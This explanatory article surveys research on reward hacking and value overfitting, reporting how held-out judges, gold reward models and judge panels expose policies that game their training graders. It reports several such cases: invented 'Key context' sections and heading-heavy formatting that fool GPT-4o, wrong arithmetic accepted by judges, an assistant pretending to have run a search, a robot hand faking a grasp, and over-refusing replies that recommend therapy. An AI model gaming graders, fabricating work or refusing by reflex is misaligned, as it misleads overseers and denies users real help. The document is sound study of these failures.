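# Held-out judge models and gold-standard graders as tests of value overfitting

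## What does a held-out grader test check?

Developers teach language models much of their conduct by grading their answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A grader scores each one for honesty, fairness, harmlessness or fidelity to a chosen character, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. In a held-out grader test, a different grader, whose scores were never used in training, scores the same answers, and the researcher compares the two sets of scores. If only the training grader's scores improve, the policy has probably learned something about that grader, and less about the quality being graded than those scores suggest.

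Factual questions make the problem easy to see because they come with an answer key. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a set of factual questions called HotpotQA. The model was rewarded whenever GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as judge, marked its answer correct. Su also tracked the model's answers to SimpleQA, a second set of questions not used in training. GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct for about 400 steps, then about 95% within a few hundred more.

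None of the other 15 runs in the batch did anything like this, so Su checked whether the policy's responses contained the reference answers. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. This is well below the peak of the curve, but Su considers it the cleaner measurement. Only 6.7% of the responses contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% for the starting model. String matching is a crude check, but the gap between 31.3% and 6.7% is wide enough to leave little doubt that the policy was no better at answering the questions than before.

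The change was in how the answers looked. They were longer and full of headings, bold type, bullets and sections labelled "Key context:", whose contents the policy had made up. On HotpotQA, 55% of the responses had such a section, against at most 13% in any other run. GPT-4o passed these responses even though it was given the correct answer every time. Random variation in the judge doesn't explain this, since its pass rate varied by about one percentage point when Su ran it five times over the same responses. Su also had GPT-4o reformat the starting model's SimpleQA answers, with instructions not to change the underlying answers, and the judged score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

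### New prompts and new graders

Holding out prompts and holding out graders guard against different failures. The SimpleQA test held out only the prompts, since its questions were new to the policy but its judge was not.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, so testing on new examples reveals the problem. An over-optimized model does get better at earning the score, even on new examples, but the score never quite matched the goal. For example, a judge that overrates answers with headings does so on every prompt, and a policy that has learned to add headings will add them on every prompt. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same judge therefore confirms that the trick generalizes.

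*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows the same thing with school arithmetic. Wang trained small policies against AI judges that were given a problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, then tested the policies on 200 held-out problems. With one pairing of policy and judge, the judge's acceptance rate on these problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps, while true accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the accepted answers were ordinary-looking wrong solutions. In an example from another pairing, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

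Many published evaluations hold out either the grading criteria or the judge model, but not both. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) trained a policy on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The prompts and criteria were new, but GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in both training and testing. The reported HealthBench gain of up to 31% relative to a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings could therefore come partly from fitting to GPT-4o-mini. The gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test is less likely to include such fitting, because a program reads the chosen letter and calls on a model only when that fails.

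New prompts are still necessary because a policy can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and changing the grader doesn't reveal this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that this can happen in OpenAI's own training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. New graders could have watched it play those levels and given it full marks, so the coin had to be moved to reveal what the agent had learned.

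### Training against a grader

The loop itself is short. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, the judge scores all 16, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become likelier and those with below-average scores become less likely. Then it starts again with the adjusted policy. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), typically works from the quantity

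$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ and the mean and standard deviation run over the answers to that one prompt. If four answers score 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, training pushes the last one up and the first two down. The 0.7 may reflect a better argument or a neater layout. The update is identical in both cases, because the score is all that enters it. This score is the proxy score, and whatever produces it is the training grader.

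One kind of training grader is a reward model, a network trained on comparisons, usually human ones, to score each answer with a number. According to *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), such models learn from millions of human preference judgments and pick up labeling artifacts and unintended biases, such as sycophancy. Another kind is an AI judge, a language model prompted or fine-tuned to score answers, as in Su's run.

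A judge often works from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. In the simplest version, the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets the first and third scores 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. Rubrics are a common way to turn a value into something a machine can score. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, gives an example for truthfulness. A user is writing a blog post on turmeric for Crohn's disease and asks whether a trial that the model cited earlier is real. The judge scores the truthfulness of the model's answer on only four criteria: whether it clearly retracts the unverifiable claim, avoids invented citations and unsupported precision, gives a calibrated summary of the evidence, and offers only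 claims that somebody could check.

Other graders use a general statement of the desired behavior. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the company's written safety policies. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe evaluate compliance by giving GPT-5 Thinking the whole Model Spec (OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave), the conversation and a short rubric. The grader scores compliance from 1 to 7 five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. A long specification makes the grader less likely to misread the value, but the grader can still favor responses with headings.

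### Value overfitting, and who else could grade

Value overfitting occurs when a policy learns value-laden behavior that one grader rewards but other competent graders of the same value do not. For example, if an honesty judge gives extra credit for phrases like "I may be mistaken", a policy trained against it could learn to add them to claims it has every reason to be sure of, and to false ones. Its honesty score would rise, but a reader who checked its claims would find as many false ones as before. The definition requires competent graders of the same value because two graders with different ideas of fairness will disagree about a policy that has overfitted to neither.

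Researchers have three main candidates for the second grader. One is a judge from another model family, meaning another developer or line with different training data and methods. Models with different names can still share biases. *Preference Leakage*, a study of judges that favor models trained on data from a model related to the judge, counts two models as related if they are the same model, if one inherits from the other, or if they belong to the same family. All three relations are worth ruling out between the training judge and the second grader.

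Another candidate is a stronger judge, which may catch an arithmetic error or missing caveat that a weaker training judge misses. But a stronger judge from the same developer may also favor answers with headings, as the training judge does. The remaining candidate is human raters whose judgments were not used to train the reward model. They have blind spots too, but probably not all the same ones.

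Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train against one judge and evaluate with a panel of three frontier models from three developers, so the held-out grader is both strong and varied. When the training judge is weak, its score on prompts kept out of training climbs steeply, while the panel's score rises much less and then levels off. The researchers call the panel a stronger reference and explicitly say it is not ground truth. The same caution applies to any gold grader, meaning the held-out grader that a study treats as its best available standard. In an older line of experiments, this was a "gold" reward model.

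### What the gap contains

A little algebra makes clear what a comparison of graders can pick up. Write the score that grader $j$ gives to answer $a$ as

$$s_j(a) = q(a) + c(a) + u_j(a) + b_j.$$

Here $q$ is the real quality of the answer, $c$ is the error that the graders share, $u_j$ is the error specific to grader $j$, and $b_j$ is a fixed bias that moves all of grader $j$'s scores up or down by the same amount. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits scores similarly. It lets the fixed bias differ from prompt to prompt, which causes no problem as long as the prompts are the same before and after training. Within a single prompt, the bias shifts every answer's score equally, so it also drops out of the GRPO formula above and the policy can't exploit it. The policy can exploit a grader's preference for headings, because that preference changes which answer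 scores highest.

Now subtract the held-out grader's score from the training grader's score on the same answers. Quality and shared error appear in both and cancel. That leaves the grader gap, $(u_T - u_H) + (b_T - b_H)$, with $T$ for the training grader and $H$ for the held-out one. Over the course of training the fixed biases stay put, so the change in the gap is

$$\Delta s_T - \Delta s_H = \Delta u_T - \Delta u_H.$$

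Only the graders' own errors are left.

Suppose the training judge gives the policy's answers an average score of 0.50 before training and 0.80 after, while the held-out judge gives them 0.45 before and 0.55 after. The gap between the judges widens from 0.05 to 0.25, so 0.20 of the training judge's 0.30 gain is specific to that judge. The other 0.10 appears in both judges' scores and is either a real improvement in quality or an error they share.

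This reading assumes that the held-out judge's own error did not change. That is a fair first guess, since training did not act on that error directly, but the answers have changed and their new style may affect it. If the held-out judge takes off 0.05 for headings, the part that belongs to quality or shared error becomes 0.15, and so does the part specific to the training judge.

The subtraction also requires both judges' scores to be on the same scale. If the held-out judge gives nearly all its scores between 0.4 and 0.6, its rise of 0.10 may be as large an improvement as the other judge's 0.30, in which case the gap only reflects the held-out judge's narrower range. Afrin and Shihab rescale each judge's scores using data kept separate from training and final evaluation. They warn that converting scores to ranks is not enough to justify adding and subtracting them.

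Both judges must also score the same answers, or quality and shared error need not cancel. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a check that did not meet this condition. Its researchers trained a policy with a Google model as judge, then had the starting and trained models write new answers for an OpenAI model to score. The result pointed in the same direction, but both the answers and the judge had changed, and the researchers call it inconclusive. Mahmoud and colleagues change only the judge, keeping the prompts, answers, rubrics and scoring formula the same.

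Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting in which what makes up the gap is known in advance. They rewarded a policy with an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a planted feature, such as self-praise. The gap between the scores with and without the bonus is therefore half the share of answers that have the feature. In six of eight settings the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the full reward kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. The ordinary judge surely has faults too, but they affect both scores equally, so this gap would not reveal a policy that exploited them.

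The same limit applies when a held-out test finds no overfitting. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports training a model to explain mathematics engagingly, using preference labels from a Qwen model. GPT-4o, which is from a different model family, rated 96.8% of the trained model's solutions engaging, against 84.2% for the starting model, and the gain was about the same size under the Qwen judge. That is good evidence against fitting to Qwen in particular, but the numbers would look the same if both judges rated solutions as more engaging just because they contained exclamation marks.

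Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot separate quality from shared error, because adding any amount to quality and subtracting it from shared error leaves every score unchanged. In the invented example, the common gain of 0.10 could be an improvement of 0.10 in quality with no shared error, or a decline of 0.10 in quality with a shared error of 0.20. Adding more judges of the same sort does not help, so some evidence has to come from outside their scores. In Su that evidence was the reference answers, and in Wang it was arithmetic. A truthfulness test can use some evidence of this kind, such as whether a cited trial exists, but a fairness test has no reference answers.

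## What happens to a gold score as a model is trained against its proxy?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran an early held-out grader test in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies from Anthropic's models, and the researchers split the comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and used the second as the held-out grader, so the test needed neither an answer key nor a second developer.

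The two scores agreed closely for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the training grader than on the held-out grader. Bai and colleagues ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter model.

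Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail on the same answers. The concern is reasonable, since both halves of the data came from one collection effort. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that both reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data. To measure how much a shared origin matters, they pretrained a small language model five times, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned five reward models from each copy. One reward model then picked the best of several answers, and the others scored its picks. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the answers gave them higher scores than reward models from other runs did. A held-out grader with the same origin as the training grader therefore misses some of the overfitting, and the policies in Bai and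 colleagues' test had probably begun to overfit before 150,000 samples.

### A gold model in place of people

Asking people to compare snapshots of the policy would be a more rigorous check, but it is slow and expensive, and fitting a curve takes many measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. Their gold model is a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and they treated its scores as the truth.

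The starting policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time while the gold model scored its answers. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and rescaled the proxies' scores against the gold model's labels, so that proxy and gold scores can be plotted on the same axis.

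They optimized the policy against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, in a loop like the one described for GRPO but with an older algorithm, PPO.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the top choice was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Many readers would still prefer the sponge. Results for single questions are this noisy, and the regular pattern appears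 only in averages over many questions.

### The two laws

To put both methods on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from where it started. Their measure is the KL divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting policy's probability of giving answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the optimized policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave once in a hundred tries, it is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n it comes to $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

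The laws use the square root of this quantity, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because Bai and colleagues had found that the reward grows roughly in a straight line with $d$ for much of training. They offer an explanation. A small change to the policy moves the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but it moves the KL divergence in proportion to the square of the size. The gold score then follows

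$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how quickly that rise slows. Gao and colleagues fit both separately for each method, so an $\alpha$ fitted to best-of-n sampling can't be used for reinforcement learning.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. The best-of-n formula returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning formula at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

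With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls to 0.8 at $d = 4$, and by $d = 5$ the whole gain is gone. But reaching $d = 4$ would mean choosing among about 24 million answers to every question, so with these numbers few people would see much of the decline. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

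Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and probably does not hold near there. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their formulas cover the gold score but not the grader gap.

The gold score also rises and then falls with newer kinds of grader. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which used rubric rewards, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with language models as the graders. They computed gold ratings from pairwise contests, as chess ratings are, and in one run the rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501.

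### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allow a higher peak gold score. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a single $\alpha$ fits proxies of every size, and that only $\beta$ shrinks as the proxy grows. Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a small decrease in $\beta$ can change the peak substantially. With an invented $\alpha$ of 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

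Training the proxy on more comparisons also helps once there are more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. The comparisons also have to be new. Four passes over the same data did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In Raychev and colleagues' runs, however, larger policies seem to have found the proxy's faults sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter grader that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and that of a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their peaks when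 the runs ended at about step 460.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy moved less per step. This is evidence against the idea that large policies move further with each step, which could explain why results measured in steps differ from results measured in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so their finding is weak support for assuming that a grader that is safe for a small policy is safe for a large one.

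Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from that point. It only kept the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with a different algorithm, and the weakest produced the highest gold rating. A strong penalty can therefore also stop a policy well short of its peak gold rating.

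Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers and train a new proxy on them, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. Each round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

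$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

New labels should therefore add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. The paper did not test this prediction, which must fail at some point because $\log k$ grows without limit.

### Why the gold score falls

Anyone who selects on a noisy measure should expect some disappointment. Let $X$ be an answer's gold score and $Z$ an independent error, so that the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

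$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of a proxy gain that carries over to the gold score. If gold scores have a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 0.25, it is 1/1.25, or 80%. Answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy then score 1.6 points above average on the gold model, and answers 4 points above average on the proxy score 3.2 points above average on the gold model. The gold score therefore rises in a straight line with the proxy score. Noise of this kind inflates proxy gains but can't make the gold score fall, so the falls that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation.

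*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how much depends on the normal distributions. Suppose the error is still independent of quality but has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very high proxy score then almost always comes from a very large error, so the average gold score sinks back towards its starting level as selection gets stricter. It can't fall below that level, because a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails. They suspect that errors in real reward models are not independent of quality.

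Gao and colleagues' explanation is that optimization moves answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in all the proxy's training comparisons, it may keep scoring longer answers higher, even past the length where more words make an answer worse. They expect this effect to account for most of the $\beta$ term.

Something similar happened with harmlessness earlier in Bai and colleagues' project. Many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. For harmlessness, the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons covered what to avoid but included little about what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like. A simple refusal was probably enough for a very good score, and the policies' harmlessness scores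 ended up at the far upper end of the range in the reward model's data.

Training against a flawed proxy does not always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy whose only fault is a fixed bias does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection among sampled answers, in which the true score can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and recover later, depending on the conditions. A single held-out score at the end of training therefore can't show whether the policy is still improving or is well past its best. To find out, the held-out grader has to score snapshots saved during training.

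### Several proxies at once

A policy should find it harder to exploit several proxies together if each has different faults. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose four proxies score an answer 0.6 and one scores it 1.6. The average is 0.8, so the policy still gains from the one proxy's mistake. The lowest score is 0.6. The average minus a penalty of half the variance is 0.72.

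Coste and colleagues also flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels in some runs, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n sampling, the two cautious methods removed the decline in the gold score with both clean and noisy labels, while plain averaging failed with noisy ones. The ensembles also raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

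These results look better than what Eisenstein and colleagues found with real human comparisons. Their ensembles also helped, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but some tricks raised the scores from every member. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the human comparison data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual consistency with the source made them shorter and removed numbers, which avoided errors but made the summaries less informative.

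Eisenstein and colleagues used two held-out graders. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that they prompted to compare answers and that had not been trained on the preference data. They found more overoptimization when PaLM 2 was the grader. The larger reward model was more accurate than any of the proxies on ordinary test data, but it may have shared some of their errors because it was trained on the same examples.

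### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimization as a simple selection problem, in which answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores and the policy has to pick a good one using only comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, the gain in gold score can be at most

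$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The square root of a logarithm appears because the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The best of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. A KL divergence of $K$ allows a policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, but the comparisons carry information about at most $2M$ answers, of which only a share $p$ are relevant. The smaller of $e^K$ and the number of relevant answers limits the gain. If $K$ is well below $\log(pM)$, the policy misses possible gains, and if it is well above, the policy is optimizing against a proxy that contains no more useful information.

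Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, which the gold model had labeled. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxies, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

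More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the labeling work by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. The 99.2% overstates how certain the exact form is, because a plain $\log M$ did almost as well for the smallest proxies (99.0%) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

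Gao and colleagues' law describes how one proxy's gold score changes with the distance $d$ during optimization, while Aouad and colleagues' fitted curve describes only the height of the peak, as a function of $M$. Aouad and colleagues' bound levels off once $K$ passes the data limit and never turns down, so it can't replace the earlier formulas for the decline. They tested only best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers, and nobody has yet checked the curve with actual policy training or human preferences.

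### Where the gold labels come from

In all the experiments with a gold model described here, from Gao and colleagues to Aouad and colleagues, the gold model produced the labels from which the proxies learned. A policy could therefore exploit only the proxy's errors in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Real labels can differ from what people want, and a policy can exploit that difference too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The labels were favorable even though the hand was empty, and a gold model that reproduced them would have scored this as a success.

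The choice of gold model can also influence which proxy looks best. Raychev and colleagues compared graders that reason before giving a verdict with graders that answer at once. The reasoning graders agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the quick graders reached a higher peak gold score. However, the gold model was also a quick grader from the same model family. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the stories from policies trained with quick graders in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance.

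Stories can at least be judged by what readers enjoy, but no model or group of raters can produce labels for honesty or fairness that are correct by definition. A reward model trained on human comparisons can get even simple cases wrong. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two replies to a question about American presidential elections. In one, the assistant admitted it didn't know and suggested a Google search. In the other, it claimed to have done the search and gave a polished answer with the wrong number of electors. The reward models strongly preferred the second reply. If one of them had been the gold model, a policy's gold score could have risen as it learned to invent search results.

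## Do gains under one AI judge survive scoring by judges from other families?

Gao and colleagues trained their proxy on the gold model's labels, so the two disagreed where the proxy failed to imitate the gold model. Developers who train with an AI judge usually use a cheap existing model, made without any input from another developer's judge, so the two judges can disagree for many other reasons. When researchers re-score trained policies with a judge from another developer, part of the gain usually survives, and how much depends on the training judge and its rubric.

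In one of the more encouraging cases, *How2Everything* (2026) used a judge called How2Judge to train three models to write how-to instructions, then scored the models again with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how many points each model gained.

| Policy | Gain under How2Judge | Gain under GPT-5 | Gain under Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
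| Olmo-3-7B | 10.6 | 11.1 | 6.8 |

The gains measured by Gemini are between 64% and 80% of those measured by How2Judge, a gap that may reflect Gemini's stricter scoring as much as mild overfitting to How2Judge. Gemini scored the untrained models only about half as high as How2Judge did, so the gains it measured are larger relative to the starting scores.

Two other results support the same conclusion. In *ActReview* (2026), GPT-5.4 helped to prepare the data, build the rubrics and score the answers of a model that writes peer reviews. Claude, which had no part in this, and human raters also preferred the model's reviews to those of three other systems. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain from training survived, because it didn't include the same model before training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026)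 has a cleaner design. Its policy only rewrites search queries, and a separate, fixed model answers from the passages that the search returns, so the policy has little chance to sway a judge with headings. Two judges from other families scored those answers without a rubric and ranked the training methods in the same order as the retrieval results did.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when the training judge is poor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts, with a separate rubric for each prompt. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight OpenAI model, judged the other. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics and grading instructions.

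On the starting policy's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors gave too much credit. In science, it gave credit against the panel's verdict on 20% of all criteria and wrongly withheld it on only 4%.

To see whether training makes this worse, Mahmoud and colleagues look at newly won credit. They take the criteria that the training judge did not credit earlier and now does, and count how many of them the whole panel rejects. The exploitation rate is

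$$\frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose GPT-4o-mini newly credits ten criteria over a stretch of training, and the panel accepts five, splits over one and unanimously rejects four. The rate is 40%, because only unanimous rejections count as exploited. If the next stretch brings only five new credits and the panel unanimously rejects three, the rate rises to 60%, although the number of false new credits has dropped from four to three. The rate measures how sound the latest gains are, but not how many there were.

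With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, roughly two thirds of the new medical credits and three quarters of the new science credits were ones that no panel judge would have granted. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rates were lower and stayed roughly flat. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They earned higher scores from the panel but were no less likely to pick up false credit.

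Some of the improvement under the weak judge also appeared in the panel's scores. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell slightly to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250, then stayed around 0.35.

The panel is not entirely independent of the training judges, since GPT-5.4 also comes from OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 shared GPT-4o-mini's leniency, it would accept some of the false credits, and the unanimity rule would then make the measured exploitation rate too low rather than too high. A mistake shared by all three panel judges is harder to guard against, even when the judges come from different developers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested judges from four labs on short factual questions. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to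 88% of cases.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all the graders with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as pass or fail. On a measure of agreement out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These results support calling GPT-4o-mini the weak judge, but they are no reason to trust any single panel member more than GPT-OSS-120B. The reasons to prefer the panel are that it has three members and that it played no part in training. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against any of these judges.

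A further check changed the rubrics as well as the judge. GPT-4.1 graded the policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations using physicians' criteria. The score of the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, like both training judges, so this is better evidence about new rubrics than about new model families.

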